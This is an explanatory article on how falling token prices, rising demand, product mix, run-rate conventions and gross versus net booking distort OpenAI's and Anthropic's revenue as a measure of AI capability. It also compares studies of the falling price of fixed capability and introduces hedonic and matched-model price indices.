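# How falling prices and rising demand distort AI revenue as a measure of capability

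## What AI revenue figures count

AI revenue is the money companies earn by selling the use of artificial intelligence models. Among the firms that build the most advanced models, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earn most of it, and their sales have grown about as fast as those of any company of their size in history. Analysts often treat that growth as a measure of how capable the models have become. Revenue does reflect capability to some extent, since businesses rarely keep paying for tools that fail them. But revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and both change quickly in this industry. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen several-fold or more a year on most measures, buyers respond to lower prices by using more, and the products they buy keep changing. Anyone using revenue to judge capability has to adjust for these changes first,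 much as statisticians adjust a country's spending for inflation before measuring its growth.

### Tokens, subscriptions, price and quantity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Companies sell the use of their models in two main ways. Under metered access, a customer's software sends requests to the model, and the seller charges for every token the model reads or writes. The seller posts a list price per million tokens, but large buyers may get discounts. Under a subscription, a person or an employer pays a fixed monthly fee for a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

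Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay per token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which describes the documents Anthropic published before its public offering. OpenAI relies more on individuals. About 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Subscription revenue doesn't show how much customers pay per token. If a subscriber doubles her use at the same monthly fee, she pays half as much per token, but the seller's revenue stays the same.

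For a single product, the identity is simple: revenue = price × quantity. Suppose a company buys the same service, at the same quality, two years running:

- Year one: 100 million tokens at $10 per million cost $1,000.
- Year two: 1 billion tokens at $1 per million cost $1,000.
- The seller's revenue has not grown, and the customer has received ten times as much service.

Economists often write such changes in log points, which are differences in natural logarithms, because they can then add growth rates together. In the example, price fell by 2.30 log points and quantity rose by 2.30, so the sum is zero.

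The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. At an elasticity of one, the lower price and the extra use cancel out, so total spending stays the same. Above one, total spending rises as the price falls, which is called the Jevons effect after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Product mix means the shares of sales going to different models, plans and uses. If customers who bought all their tokens from a model at $1 per million move half of them to a model at $10, the average price per million rises from $1 to $5.50, though no seller has changed a price. A price index, or deflator, tracks price changes while excluding shifts in product mix as far as possible. Dividing nominal revenue (the dollars customers actually paid) by the index leaves the change in quantity.

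Falling prices, expanding demand and changes in the mix of models sold all distort AI revenue as a measure of capability. Falling prices make revenue grow more slowly than the service delivered. Expanding demand has the opposite effect, because cheaper access draws in uses that were not worth paying for before, and revenue can then rise in a year when no model improved. Changes in mix can push either way, since a shift towards expensive models raises revenue per token and looks like inflation, while a shift towards small, cheap models looks like a price cut. Because all three act at once, nominal revenue alone is not enough to work out how much each contributes.

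### The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic

Private companies publish few accounts, so most of the history comes as run rates, which multiply recent revenue, usually about a month's, up to a yearly figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, which compiles data on AI progress, adds together the run rates of Anthropic and the larger rival it was overtaking, because Anthropic's growth alone partly reflects customers changing supplier. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the beginning of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the beginning of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The implied annual growth factors are 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5.

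The last factor, 7.5, extends the 3.5-fold growth in combined revenue since January to a full year, and it assumes that the $105 billion figure dates from mid-August. Dates in such a series are imprecise. Anthropic's $65 billion share is a figure for the end of July, which Reuters attributed to one person familiar with the matter in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The annual factor would be 8.6 if the whole $105 billion dated from the end of July and 6.5 if it dated from the end of August. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally. They also saw signs of slowing within the year, as the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled to about $55 billion in the first quarter, then took around four months to double again.

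Newer figures are better sourced for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic gave a run rate of about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The latest OpenAI figures come from unnamed sources, and they conflict. Mills (2026), in the Axios story *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion on September 29. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), gave $50 billion for the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The measure in that story adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use.

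The two accounts, $50 billion and $70 billion, are therefore about $20 billion apart for the same date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing one person, reports that the company took in $10 billion in the three months to September, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. A business growing smoothly at that speed ends the quarter selling at about 1.2 times its average pace for the quarter. For OpenAI, that would be about $49 billion a year, close to the $50 billion figure. Reaching $70 billion would require either a sudden jump in the last weeks of September or a wider definition of revenue, perhaps one that counts sales by partners in full.

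| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1B | | You and Bye |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5B | 3.1 | You and Bye |
| Start of 2026 | $30B | 4.7 | You and Bye |
| August 2026 | $105B | 7.5 (annualised from January) | You and Bye, from press reports |
| End of September 2026 | about $121B | 6.4 (annualised from January) | Anthropic's filing ($71B); unnamed sources on OpenAI ($50B) |
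| End of October 2026 | about $131B | 5.9 (annualised from January) | Anthropic's filing ($81B); OpenAI as in September |

Using the Axios figure instead of the Journal's would change the September row to $141 billion and the growth factor to 7.9. Whether growth sped up or slowed after August therefore depends on one disputed figure for one company. Growth slowed if we use the Journal's figure, which is better supported.

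Forecasters extrapolate from these revenue figures. In an exercise they call very naive, You and Bye note that if frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

### Run rate or booked revenue

A run rate is a projection, while booked revenue is what a company records, under accounting rules, for service it has already delivered in a given period. No such rules govern run rates, and companies define them differently, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by consumption by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column by Karen Kwok quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI's method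 is similar, multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information.

Multiplying by 13 also multiplies anything unusual about those four weeks. A $100 million burst of use, such as one customer migrating an old code base, temporarily adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. This could matter for Anthropic because its sales are uneven. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

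Booked revenue avoids this problem, but it lags. A calendar year's revenue averages over the whole year, so comparing consecutive years roughly measures growth from one summer to the next. Comparing run rates from one January to the next measures growth during the calendar year. The two methods would give the same factor if growth were steady, but it has not been. Anthropic's booked revenue grew almost 12-fold, from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, while its run rate grew 9-fold over 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion. The booked comparison included growth from the second half of 2024.

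The lag can also hide a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206 percent, or about thirteen-fold, on the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Quarterly revenue in the same filing, according to the investment research site Sacra, was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Revenue therefore grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Kept up for a year, the second quarter's rate would increase revenue 36-fold and the third quarter's 4.6-fold.

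Trailing revenue, the sum over the past twelve months, lags in the same way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's at $35 billion on September 30, with $16.8 billion of that from the last three months. The run rate on the same day was about twice the trailing figure. Treating the run rate as money already earned would therefore overstate the past year's revenue by a factor of two, and treating the trailing figure as the current size of the business would understate that size by half.

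Quarterly booked revenue is easier to adjust for price than a run rate because it covers a definite three months, so an analyst can divide it by the average of a price index over the same months. A run rate calculated by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 doesn't match a definite period in this way. If prices fall halfway through the four weeks, the run rate reflects only half the effect at first and all of it a few weeks later. On quarterly figures, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by about 48 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 4.8-fold at an annual rate, compared with the 6.4-fold annual rate that run rates give for January to September. Part of that gap is real, since revenue grew faster in the first half of the year than in the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly figures come from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while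 OpenAI's come from people who saw a presentation to investors. Quarterly figures also have limited coverage, and before 2026 run rates are often the only figures available for both companies.

### Gross or net booking of cloud sales

Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models through their existing accounts on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, rather than from the companies that built them. For Claude, the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes. How the sale is recorded depends on which party is the principal and which the agent, accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The principal is the party that controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.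 Anthropic regards itself as the principal and uses gross booking. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense.

OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and records only its own share, a practice called net booking. It books 20 cents per dollar of tokens sold this way, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. One of them said gross counting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annual run rate, which The Decoder put at around $25 billion. If both figures date from the same spring weeks, as seems likely, gross counting would have raised the run rate by as much as about a third. OpenAI also gives Microsoft 20 percent of its other revenue, but it reports that revenue gross, before the deduction.

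Both treatments comply with US accounting rules, and both companies have an interest in how outsiders see them. In an internal memo that The Verge obtained, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued that Anthropic's run rate looks meaningfully smaller without its arrangements with Amazon and Google. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* was somewhat cautious about the accusation because the methods behind such metrics are so opaque that anyone can attack them.

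Anthropic's filing allows a rough test of her point. Gross booking raises the level of revenue, and it also raises growth if the share of sales going through cloud platforms increases. That share rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, when the company spent $120 million in total on sales, marketing and partnerships. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the growth in gross revenue over the same year, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion, at about 14 times. Subtracting the fees from both periods lowers that to between 11.7 and 13 times, depending on how much of the $120 million went to channel partners.

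Gross accounting therefore overstates Anthropic's growth, but only modestly next to a fourteen-fold rise. The effect on the two companies' combined growth is similar in size. Anthropic, which books revenue gross, rose from 30 percent of the combined total in January to a little over 60 percent in October. Deducting a sixth of its October run rate for partner fees, and a tenth to a sixth of its January run rate, lowers the combined annual growth factor from 5.9 to roughly 5.4. The disagreement over OpenAI's September run rate changed that factor by three times as much.

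Net booking can make prices appear to fall when customers are paying the same amount. If a customer moves $1 of monthly spending from OpenAI's own service to Azure and keeps using the same model for the same number of tokens, OpenAI's recorded revenue drops by 80 cents, because it books only its 20-cent share. Dividing OpenAI's revenue from that customer by the tokens used would then suggest an 80 percent price cut.

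### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the revenue of companies at different points in the supply chain also counts some of the same money more than once. Application companies such as Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, buy model access from OpenAI or Anthropic and resell it inside their own products. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* estimates that out of $100 a Cursor customer pays, roughly $60 goes to the model developer for tokens, and roughly $30 of that goes on to a cloud provider for computing. Together, the three companies would report about $190 in revenue from $100 of customer spending.

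Exponential View, the research group of the analyst Azeem Azhar, removes the overlap by modelling each large company's accounts and crediting it only with the value it adds, so the application gets $40, the model developer $30 and the cloud $30. Its deduplicated estimate for the whole generative AI industry was $110 billion over the past twelve months and $175 billion at the annualised rate as of June 2026. The AI Daily Brief reports the same two totals. If revenue grows steadily by a factor G each year, the ratio of the current annualised rate to the trailing twelve-month total is ln G ÷ (1 − 1/G). Here that ratio is 1.6, which corresponds to a G of about 2.8. This is well below the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, so on this estimate the two companies were growing faster than the rest of the industry, while the industry's revenue nearly tripled.

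Double counting distorts growth rates when customers change how they buy. Suppose a customer pays a model developer $100 directly, and the developer spends $30 of it on cloud computing. Adding the developer's and the cloud provider's revenue gives $130. If the customer instead pays the $100 to an application, which pays the developer $60 to use the same model, the total rises 46 percent to $190 even though the customer spends no more, and the developer's revenue falls to $60. If the customer then leaves the application for the developer's own coding tool, the total falls back to $130 and the developer's revenue grows by two thirds. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from this kind of switch, given how much of it came from coding tools, but the published figures do not allow an estimate.

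Differences in definition alone can produce very large gaps between revenue estimates. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares three widely cited totals for enterprise AI revenue in 2025 and finds that they differ by a factor of 40, though none is wrong by its own definition. One of them, the investment firm Menlo Ventures' estimate of $37 billion, covers only generative AI spending in the United States. Dubach's own census of 68 vendors, after removing double counts, gives a minimum of $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion.

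Some sales are poor evidence of ordinary demand even when they are counted only once. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, and Mint's account suggests that these probably include other AI laboratories buying Claude's answers to train their own models. Such buyers pay for capability, but their purpose has little to do with how useful the model is at work.

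The revenue of model developers alone is better suited to price adjustment than the whole-market estimate, because list prices and developer revenue both relate to developers' sales of tokens. Epoch AI's earlier estimates also used this narrower measure. They counted only what external customers paid companies to use the companies' own models, and fitted exponential trends to figures from media reports. The whole-market estimate measures how much end customers spend, so adjusting it for price would also require the prices of thousands of applications.

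## Measure the price of a fixed level of capability

To adjust revenue for price, an analyst needs a product whose price she can follow over time, but AI companies usually replace their leading models with better ones every few months. A 2023 price and a 2026 price are therefore usually for different goods. One solution is to hold performance constant instead. Researchers pick a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. This is the fixed-capability price. Four studies since 2024 have estimated how quickly it falls. Their estimates range from about fivefold to 900-fold a year, mostly because the researchers chose different scores, tests and periods.

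### The threshold method, step by step

In 2025 Epoch AI used this method to measure the price of inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Epoch published the price of each model that set a new low, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Its best-known result is for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

1. Choose the benchmark and the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly in March 2023, and Epoch took that score as the threshold.
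2. Reduce each model's prices to one number. Sellers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for the tokens it writes. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, and Epoch's figure of $37.50 corresponds to three tokens read for each one written.
3. Go through the models in order of release, drop any that score below 33 percent, and keep each one that costs less than every model before it.
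4. Take the logarithms of the remaining prices and fit a straight line through them over time. The slope of the line is the rate of decline.

Step 3 leaves six models:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
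| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls by about 3.7 log points a year, which is Epoch's 40-fold annual decline. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a slower decline of 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The rates differ because the fitted line starts at $53, well above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

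Neither rate describes the price's path very well. The price fell 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024, then 8 percent over the next seven months. The fixed-capability price drops suddenly when a seller releases a small model that reaches the threshold, so one model's score can determine when the drop happens. Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's cheapest model, cut the price twelvefold with a score of exactly 33 percent. If it had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at $6.00 for another six weeks, until new models from Mistral and Meta reached the threshold at $1.20 and $0.89. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average, which is close enough to the 33 percent threshold for luck to matter.

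### Estimates from token prices

Appenzeller (2024) made an early estimate of the price of a fixed level of capability in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. He took old prices from the Internet Archive and averaged each model's input and output prices. To keep the search simple, he considered only OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models, and Meta's Llama models, the last of which competing companies host and sell.

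When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the hosting company Together.ai sold a small Llama model that reached the same score for $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. Appenzeller found that the price of a model scoring 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

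Epoch's data support Appenzeller's figure for the lower score. Epoch tracked the price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 across more developers, and its fitted prices fall about twelvefold a year. Covering only three model families therefore seems to have had little effect on Appenzeller's estimate at that level.

Appenzeller attributed the decline to six causes:

- cheaper computing on newer chips
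- running models at lower numerical precision
- more efficient software
- smaller models that match older, larger ones
- better training after the main training run
- competition among companies that host open models, which cut profit margins

Price declines can overstate gains in capability, because a seller who accepts a thinner margin lowers the price of a fixed level of capability without any advance in AI. Appenzeller also noticed that the best models were not getting cheaper. OpenAI's leading model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

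Epoch AI's 2025 study extended the method to six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two versions of a mathematics test, a set of short programming problems called HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In its review of the year's work, Epoch AI described the finding as a more than tenfold drop in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

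### From price per token to cost per question

Estimates based on token prices assume that a token from one model does as much work as a token from another. That was a fair approximation while models answered questions directly. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Such models become more accurate as users spend more on running them, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, even though running a model at any given level of accuracy quickly gets cheaper. The price per token alone can't capture both effects. Researchers therefore moved to the cost of answering a question:

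cost per question = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price)

Suppose one model writes 500 tokens per answer at $10 per million, and its successor writes 10,000 tokens at $2 per million. The price per token falls by 80%, but the price of an answer rises from half a cent to two cents.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows the same pattern in real data. On questions that both older and newer models had answered with full credit, the median full-credit answer cost $0.052 from models released before 2026 and $0.039 from models released since July 2026, a fall of only a quarter. The median fell because cheaper models had become able to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a full-credit answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Yet the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. The threshold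 method counts only the cheapest model that reaches the score, while the median also includes expensive models that answer correctly.

In a November 2025 study of the cost of running benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues matched scores to historical prices and found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They then estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms, which let a model reach the same score with less computation. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so that changes in developers' profit margins would distort the result less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the results for the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software faults). Hardware performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, and dividing that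 out left an improvement of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

Algorithmic and hardware gains together make about fourfold a year, just below the five- to tenfold range. In log points, the algorithmic part is 1.1 and the hardware part about 0.26, out of a total of 1.6 to 2.3, so algorithms account for between half and two thirds of the overall fall. The remainder may come from falling margins and from differences between open and closed models, though subtracting one group's average from another's is only a rough method. The algorithmic estimate is also imprecise. On GPQA Diamond the gain was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and the rate depended strongly on the score chosen.

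Gundlach and colleagues also found that running a benchmark on the best models had become more expensive, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Developers keep raising the top score, and the last few points cost the most. On *Razavi-Bench*, a score of about 88 percent costs less than $3 for 150 answers, and a score of about 95 percent costs about $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, costs another $20. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. A customer who always wants the best answers may therefore pay more in a year when the price of a fixed level of capability falls tenfold.

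The most recent estimate comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they measured cost per question on five benchmarks with data starting in 2023: two mathematics tests (OTIS Mock AIME and the first three tiers of FrontierMath), GPQA Diamond, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each level of performance, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time, including the cost of all the tokens the model used.

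The cost of a fixed level of capability fell by about 47 percent a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴, or about 8 percent, of the original cost remains. This is the 13-fold annual decline that Epoch AI (2026) gave as its headline figure, or about 2.5 log points a year. The cost of solving the game puzzles fell by 39 to 43 percent a quarter, or seven- to ninefold a year. The cost for mathematics fell faster, by 50 to 52 percent a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year.

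Emberson and Roodman compared this with earlier technologies. Household electricity in the United States got cheaper by a factor of 1.05 a year between 1892 and 1973, lithium-ion batteries by 1.16 between 1991 and 2024, computing by 1.51 between 1940 and 2001, and DNA sequencing by 1.84 between 2001 and 2025. In log points, the cost of AI fell about four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. They acknowledge, though, that the older series use market prices for products that were probably more uniform. The AI series uses the lowest price available at each moment, which will usually fall faster than the average price buyers pay when few of them switch to the cheapest option.

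Epoch's chart of the whole period puts the total price decline at a factor of hundreds of thousands in about five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. However, Epoch tracked costs only from 2023 onwards and estimated the earlier years from the later trend and outside research. Three years of 13-fold annual declines would total about 2,200-fold. The researchers warned against treating their figures as exact, because they had three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to take an average.

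### The fall from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

The study's main example uses GPQA Diamond again, at a much higher score than GPT-4's. Emberson and Roodman adjusted the scores for guessing, so that a model that picks answers at random scores zero:

adjusted score = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

An adjusted score of 75 percent therefore means answering 81.25 percent of the questions correctly. Pplware reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached that level at an average cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

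Part of that fall came from a single pricing decision. Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut both prices by 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The figure of $0.0004 a question very probably uses the lower prices, because that amount buys at most 333 output tokens at $1.20 per million, enough for a short piece of reasoning, but at most 67 at $6. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains, some of which GPT-5.6 had helped to find. Competition may also have played a part, since the cut brought Luna close to the prices of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Buyers can't tell from a list price how much of a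 cut reflects lower costs and how much reflects a thinner margin.

The annual rate also depends on o3's release date. Pplware gives January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI's own list of models gives April 16. Pplware may have confused o3 with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on January 31. Measured from April 16 to the price cut, the 725-fold fall took about fifteen and a half months, a rate of roughly 170-fold a year. Measured from January 31, it took 18 months, a rate of about 80-fold a year. Both rates are far above the study's average of 13-fold, so the example is an extreme case and would make a poor general price index.

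Another comparison covers a shorter period. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) reports that by the end of July Luna, on its highest setting, matched GPT-5.4's overall score of 51 at about one-thirteenth of the token price. Before the July 30 price cut, GPT-5.4's tokens cost only 2.5 times as much as Luna's. This comparison uses only token prices, not the number of tokens each model used. If Luna needed more tokens to reach the same score, the cost of the work fell by less than the price per token.

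### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark alone can change the rate several-fold. Epoch's 2025 data include GPT-4's level of performance on four benchmarks, all starting from the same model, price ($37.50) and month. The annual rates below come from Epoch's fitted prices.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Lowest price by the end of the series | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | $0.18 (February 2025) | about 16-fold |
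| HumanEval | 67% | $0.10 (July 2024) | about 37-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | $0.12 (December 2024) | about 40-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | $0.07 (October 2024) | about 76-fold |

GPT-4 did well on some of these tests and poorly on others. Reaching 86 percent on MMLU requires broad knowledge, and no cheap model did it until Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. A much smaller model could match GPT-4 on HumanEval. "GPT-4 level" therefore means something different on each benchmark, and its price has a different history on each.

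The steepest annual rates come from short periods. Epoch AI's 900-fold figure is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between May and December 2024. The annual rate is extrapolated from that 63-fold fall over seven months, using a line based on four prices. The 9-fold figure comes from a longer series, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, where the price fell from $2.00 to $0.07 in 19 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops occurred in the most recent year of its data and might not persist.

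Even on the same test, an analyst who tracks a newly reached level of performance will measure a much faster price decline than one who tracks a level that many models passed long ago. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell 66 percent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a level was first reached, slowing to 32 percent a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the slowdown was clear in only three of the five benchmarks. If the pace slowed evenly in log points, the price of a new level would fall about 350-fold in its first two years.

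One possible reason is that a developer that reaches a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman suggested this explanation but did not test it. The method may also contribute, because the first model to reach a level is often large and expensive, and its price is the only one available at that date. The series therefore starts high and falls quickly as smaller models reach the same level, even if nobody used the large model for questions of that difficulty.

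Training models to do well on a benchmark, sometimes called benchmaxxing, can make the price of a capability appear to fall faster than it does. Suppose a developer trains a small model on thousands of problems that resemble those in a popular mathematics test. The model reaches the threshold and sets a new low price, but it may still be worse than the older model at the work customers pay for. In that case, the threshold method would record a price cut for a capability that customers didn't receive.

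There are some signs that tuning models to benchmarks exaggerates the fall in price. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* reports that its positions were generated by computer and appear in no other source, so developers could not have trained on the exact questions. Costs fell more slowly on the two game benchmarks than on the two mathematics tests, but developers have also worked hard to improve mathematical reasoning in general, which would produce the same gap. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tests for tuning more directly with a hedonic index, which relates price to quality across all the models on sale. Excluding six benchmarks flagged for possible contamination barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of the three statistical treatments it lowered the measured rate of decline by 0.40 to 0.51 log points a year. If tuning added the same amount to Epoch's estimate, removing it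 would reduce the 13-fold decline to about eightfold. This comparison is only rough because the two methods differ so much, but it suggests that tuning accounts for some of the measured fall and not most of it.

Two of the four studies, by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman, measured the cost of running benchmarks across many levels of performance, so they can be compared fairly directly. Their rates of decline, five- to tenfold and 13-fold a year, are much closer together than Epoch's earlier range of 9- to 900-fold. For a model's general level of performance, a decline of five- to 15-fold a year fits the evidence better than the far higher rates for single thresholds.

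### Buyers who do not switch

All of these estimates describe a buyer who immediately switches to the cheapest model on the market that is good enough. Real users don't constantly switch models, as Pplware notes in its account of the study's limitations, so they don't get the same savings. A company changing models has to test the new one on its own work and adjust its software, and it may have a discount from its current supplier.

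A company that is slow to switch suppliers may still see its price fall at the same long-run rate as the lowest price. If the lowest price falls 47 percent every quarter, a company that switches to the cheapest supplier only once a year, in January, pays about twice as much over the year as one that switches every quarter. But its price still falls about 13-fold each January, so an index based on the lowest price would match its long-run rate of decline while understating what it pays for most of the year.

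This rate overstates the fall in the prices customers pay when they stay with one model or move up to a better one. List prices of individual models change little while they remain on sale. A matched-model index, which compares each model's price only with its own earlier price, fell by 0.07 log points a year in Zhu's data. Customers who move up may pay more per token. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models, launched in July 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4 in March.

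Suppose three companies each spent $1,000 a month on GPT-5.4 in March and still use the same number of tokens in August. One stays with GPT-5.4 and still pays $1,000. Another moves to Luna, which has the same overall score, and pays $80. The third moves to Sol and pays $2,000. OpenAI's revenue from the three rises from $3,000 to $3,080, while the fixed-capability price at GPT-5.4's level falls 12.5-fold. Dividing revenue by that price would give almost 13-fold growth in the volume of service, even though no company bought more tokens and only one got a better model.

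## Build a price index for the models on sale

The fixed-capability price tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but revenue comes from everything a company sells. A customer who needed GPT-5.6 Sol saved nothing when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna. To divide revenue by a price index, an analyst needs one that covers all the models on sale and holds quality constant as new models replace old ones. Statisticians have two standard methods, the matched-model index and the hedonic index. For AI, the choice between them changes the measured rate of price decline about sevenfold.

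### Matched-model and hedonic indices

A matched-model index compares each model's price this month with the same model's price last month, then averages the changes. It needs no measure of quality, because it never compares two different models. Its weakness is how it handles new models. A model launched in May has no April price, so the index first includes it in June, by comparing its June and May prices. If it launched at the same price as a much weaker model, the index never picks up the improvement. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Products that leave a market may not resemble those that stay, so an index limited to products on sale in both periods suffers from selection bias, especially when products turn over quickly.

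A hedonic index estimates what the market charges for quality itself. Zhu uses this regression:

log p_et = α + β θ_e + δ_t + ε_et

- p_et is the posted price of listing e in month t. A listing is one model on one provider's price list, and the logarithm is natural.
- θ_e is the capability of the model in that listing, estimated from benchmark scores.
- α is a constant that sets the overall price level.
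- β is the price the market puts on capability, measured as the rise in log price for each extra unit of θ.
- δ_t is the month effect. It shows how much higher or lower prices are in month t than in the first month, for a model of the same capability.
- ε_et is whatever part of the price capability and the month don't explain, such as a brand's reputation or a faster service.

The month effects are the log of the price index. If δ falls by 0.10 from one month to the next, a model of the same capability costs about 10 percent less.

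The regression has a separate δ for every month, so its residuals average zero within each month. The average log price in a month is therefore exactly α + β × (average θ) + δ_t. Subtracting the same expression for the previous month leaves:

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average θ

The index therefore falls when sellers cut prices or when the models on sale get better at the same price. β determines how much a given improvement lowers the index.

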